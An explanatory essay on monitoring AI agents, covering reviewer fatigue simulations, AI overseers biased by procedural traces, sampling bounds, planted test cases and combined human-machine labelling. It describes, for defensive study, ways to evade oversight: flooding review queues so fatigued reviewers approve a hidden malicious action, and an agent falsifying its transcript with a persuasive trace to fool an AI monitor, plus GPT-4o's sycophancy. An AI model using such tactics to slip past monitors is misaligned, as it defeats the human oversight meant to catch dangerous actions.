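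Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to ask what fatigue would do to the oversight of AI agents. An automated guard gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score, then either allows the action or sends it to a reviewer for approval. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity, and then gets steadily worse:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never below 0.2

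A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, half of those around the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onward. Turan ran this on 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be hard to classify.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
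|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

*Simulation results from Turan.*

The guard is safest when it sends an intermediate share of actions for review. If it sends too few, it lets dangerous actions through itself, and if it sends too many, the reviewer tires and approves them. The reviewer's capacity matters at least as much as the share sent. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, choosing the best share instead of reviewing everything lowers the miss rate by 15 percentage points, and doubling the capacity lowers it by another 20. A developer could double capacity by hiring more reviewers or giving them shorter shifts.

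An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Turan simulated someone who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. Someone who wanted to hide a pathogen project could similarly flood the review queue with borderline virology questions from other accounts.

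The study had no human participants. Turan says that the result follows from assuming that reviewers get worse as they work, and that the published evidence for fatigue doesn't establish the shape of that decline. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. They also disagree about what counts as risky. Three AI personas with different attitudes to risk, which Turan used as stand-ins for reviewers, reached a kappa of only 0.52 on the same 125 actions. The simulation is a good reason to measure fatigue in real reviewers of agents, which Turan proposes as the next step.

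### AI reviewers have their own bias

AI models don't get tired the way human reviewers do, so developers increasingly have one model check another's work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether such an overseer is swayed by a "procedural trace", the checked model's account of the steps it took. The worry was that a confident account would lead the overseer to accept bad work.

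Each of 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several criteria, such as a low price and good service. The overseer saw the candidates, excerpts from real customer reviews and a recommendation that was either correct or broke exactly one criterion. When the recommendation was wrong, the excerpts always included one that exposed the error. Chen and colleagues varied the trace, from none at all to a long one that included a claim to have verified the criterion in question. Five AI models made 4,551 usable judgments.

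The overseers caught about 99% of the errors when given no trace and all of them when given a detailed one. But detailed traces also led them to reject more correct recommendations. When the excerpts didn't name the restaurant they described, the overseers rejected 39% of correct recommendations without a trace and 60% with a detailed one. These figures pool five models with quite different results. The rejection rates of two versions of Claude Opus barely changed, while one of the three open-weight models rejected nearly everything.

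In about 60% of the false alarms, the overseer's output included a complaint that it was unclear which restaurant an excerpt was about. Adding the restaurant's name to each excerpt eliminated that complaint and greatly reduced the false alarms, though false alarms from the open-weight models still increased with trace length. This simple fix applies directly to agent monitoring, where an overseer that receives a network log and a transcript should also receive the identifiers that show which log entries belong to which agent.

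Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how common flawed recommendations are. With equal numbers of correct and flawed recommendations, Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed trace is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. A missed pathogen project would easily be that harmful. But if only one item in 1,000 were flawed, the detailed trace would produce about 210 extra false alarms per 1,000 items to prevent 0.014 misses, and a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful. People would also have to deal with those false alarms, which would bring back the fatigue that the AI overseer was supposed to relieve.

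The experiment included no human reviewers for comparison, and picking restaurants is very different from investigating agents. Its errors were also easy to see, whereas an agent that falsifies its transcript hides the evidence, and a persuasive trace might well help it do so.

### What a clean random sample proves

Reviewers who see only flagged conversations can't learn what the monitor misses. The obvious remedy is to have them read some unflagged conversations, chosen at random. Suppose they read 30,000 and find nothing dangerous. If *p* is the true share of dangerous conversations among those the monitor didn't flag, the chance of finding none in *n* is

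(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If reviewers find no cases in a random sample of *n* conversations, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is the rate at which the chance of finding none would be 5%. For a large sample, this bound is very close to 3/*n*, so for 30,000 conversations it is 1 in 10,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a clean sample of that size is therefore still compatible with 10,000 missed cases a day.

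Reading 30,000 conversations at five minutes each would also take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. To bring the upper bound on missed cases down to 10, reviewers would have to read 30 million conversations and find nothing. If 10 of the 100 million conversations were dangerous, a sample of 30,000 would have only a 0.3% chance of including even one, so reviewers could barely use a clean sample to distinguish 10 dangerous conversations from none.

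The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous conversation they read. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 20,000. Reviewers who have read thousands of harmless conversations in a row may well recognise fewer than half.

A developer can get much more from the same effort by sampling where misses are most likely. Suppose a million conversations scored just below the monitor's threshold. If reviewers read 30,000 of those at random and find nothing, the upper bound on misses in that group is about 100. Some of the sample should still come from the other 99 million conversations, which this bound doesn't cover, because a well-disguised dangerous conversation might score very low. OpenAI can randomly sample as much as 5% of unflagged agent traffic only because a model reads the sample first.

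### Planted cases

A random sample can't measure recall if it contains no dangerous conversations, but a developer can write some, mix them into ordinary traffic, and count how many the monitor flags and how many the reviewers then escalate. If 180 of 200 planted conversations are flagged and escalated, recall on cases like these is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85–94%. Random sampling would require 30 million conversations instead of 200.

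Planted cases can also show which task is failing. If the monitor flags 190 cases, reviewers correctly identify 185 and managers act on 90, the main failure is in how managers respond, so the developer doesn't need a better classifier. Cases known to be harmless are just as useful because they show how often reviewers reject innocent work. The experiment by Chen and colleagues includes a correct and a flawed version of every task, and they recommend tracking an AI overseer's false alarms on known good work alongside its accuracy.

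The result holds only for dangers that someone thought to plant. A test of GPT-4o with planted cases would not have revealed sycophancy unless a tester had already suspected it. The developer can reduce this problem by asking outsiders to write cases without telling the reviewers what kind to expect, but the outsiders can still only write cases for dangers they think of.

Testing may also change how reviewers behave. When planted cases are frequent, reviewers have more reason to pay attention, so they may catch a larger share of planted cases than of real attacks that turn up once a year. Staff could also learn that an alarming alert is usually a drill, which is dangerous if they have to stop a real attack. To prevent this, the developer should wait until staff have decided how to respond to a case before revealing that it was planted.

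### Combining machine and human labels

For behaviour that is fairly common, a few human labels can correct a large number of machine labels. A simple version has the form

estimated rate = machine's rate on all conversations + average of (human label − machine label) on a random sample

where a label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model reads a million conversations and labels 1% of them as violations. People then check a random 5,000, of which the model had labelled 50 as violations. They agree with 40 of the 50 and find 5 that it missed, so the true count in the sample is 45. The correction is −5/5,000, or −0.1 percentage points, and the estimate is 0.9%.

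Human labels alone would also have given an estimate of 0.9% from this sample, but with a margin of error of about 0.26 percentage points. Combining them with the model's labels reduces the margin to about 0.15 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes mainly from the 15 conversations on which the people and the model disagreed. With a better model, there would be fewer disagreements, and each human label would reduce the margin of error more.

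Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, apply this idea to a continuous stream with a method called prediction-powered risk monitoring. It combines many machine labels with a small set of true labels to calculate a lower bound on the current risk, which remains valid however often someone checks it. A developer could raise the alarm when the bound exceeds the risk she will accept. This keeps false alarms rare, which helps reduce fatigue. But the true risk may be higher than the bound, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the risk is low.

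The method would have suited GPT-4o, whose sycophancy appeared in a large number of conversations, if someone had defined sycophancy and begun labelling it. It is nearly useless for finding ten dangerous conversations among 100 million. A sample of 5,000 conversations reviewed by humans would almost certainly contain none of the ten, so it couldn't correct the machine's mistakes about them, and the estimate would depend entirely on the machine.

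### Dividing the work

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Rao and colleagues, lists the difficulty of expanding human monitoring as fast as companies release AI systems, and does not settle how to combine human and automated monitoring. The three cases suggest part of an answer. Only automated monitors can read all the traffic, and in Tumbler Ridge and at AISI they worked well for signals that somebody had already defined. Human reviewers are better used on the few cases whose meaning depends on facts outside the log, and on odd behaviour that fits no category.

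Reviewers also need to know what happens if they remain unsure. A developer can stop an agent in a test by default, as OpenAI now does when staff can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. An unnecessary pause wastes only a few hours of computing, but a police visit to an innocent user does much more harm. Referring every uncertain case to the police would therefore be a bad rule for violent chats. A developer could instead restrict the account and have an outside expert review each disputed case within a day.

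Reviewers who disagree with a decision need somewhere to take their objection. O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 plan lets any employee raise an alarm without a predefined trigger, but an alarm achieves little if the managers who made the decision can dismiss it without giving a reason. If British Columbia's claim about the OpenAI reviewers is correct, a rule that sends such disagreements to someone who wasn't involved in the decision might have helped more than any improvement to the classifier.

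Developers could also measure how well their testers' hunches predict problems. Before each release, every tester would record whether anything felt wrong, and the company would compare these notes with the problems that emerged later. If testers had doubts about 20 updates and 5 of those caused trouble, their hunches would have a precision of 25%. That would be 2,500 times the precision of the alerts in the security centre that Ndichu and colleagues describe, and would easily justify holding a release for a few days while someone investigated the testers' doubts.
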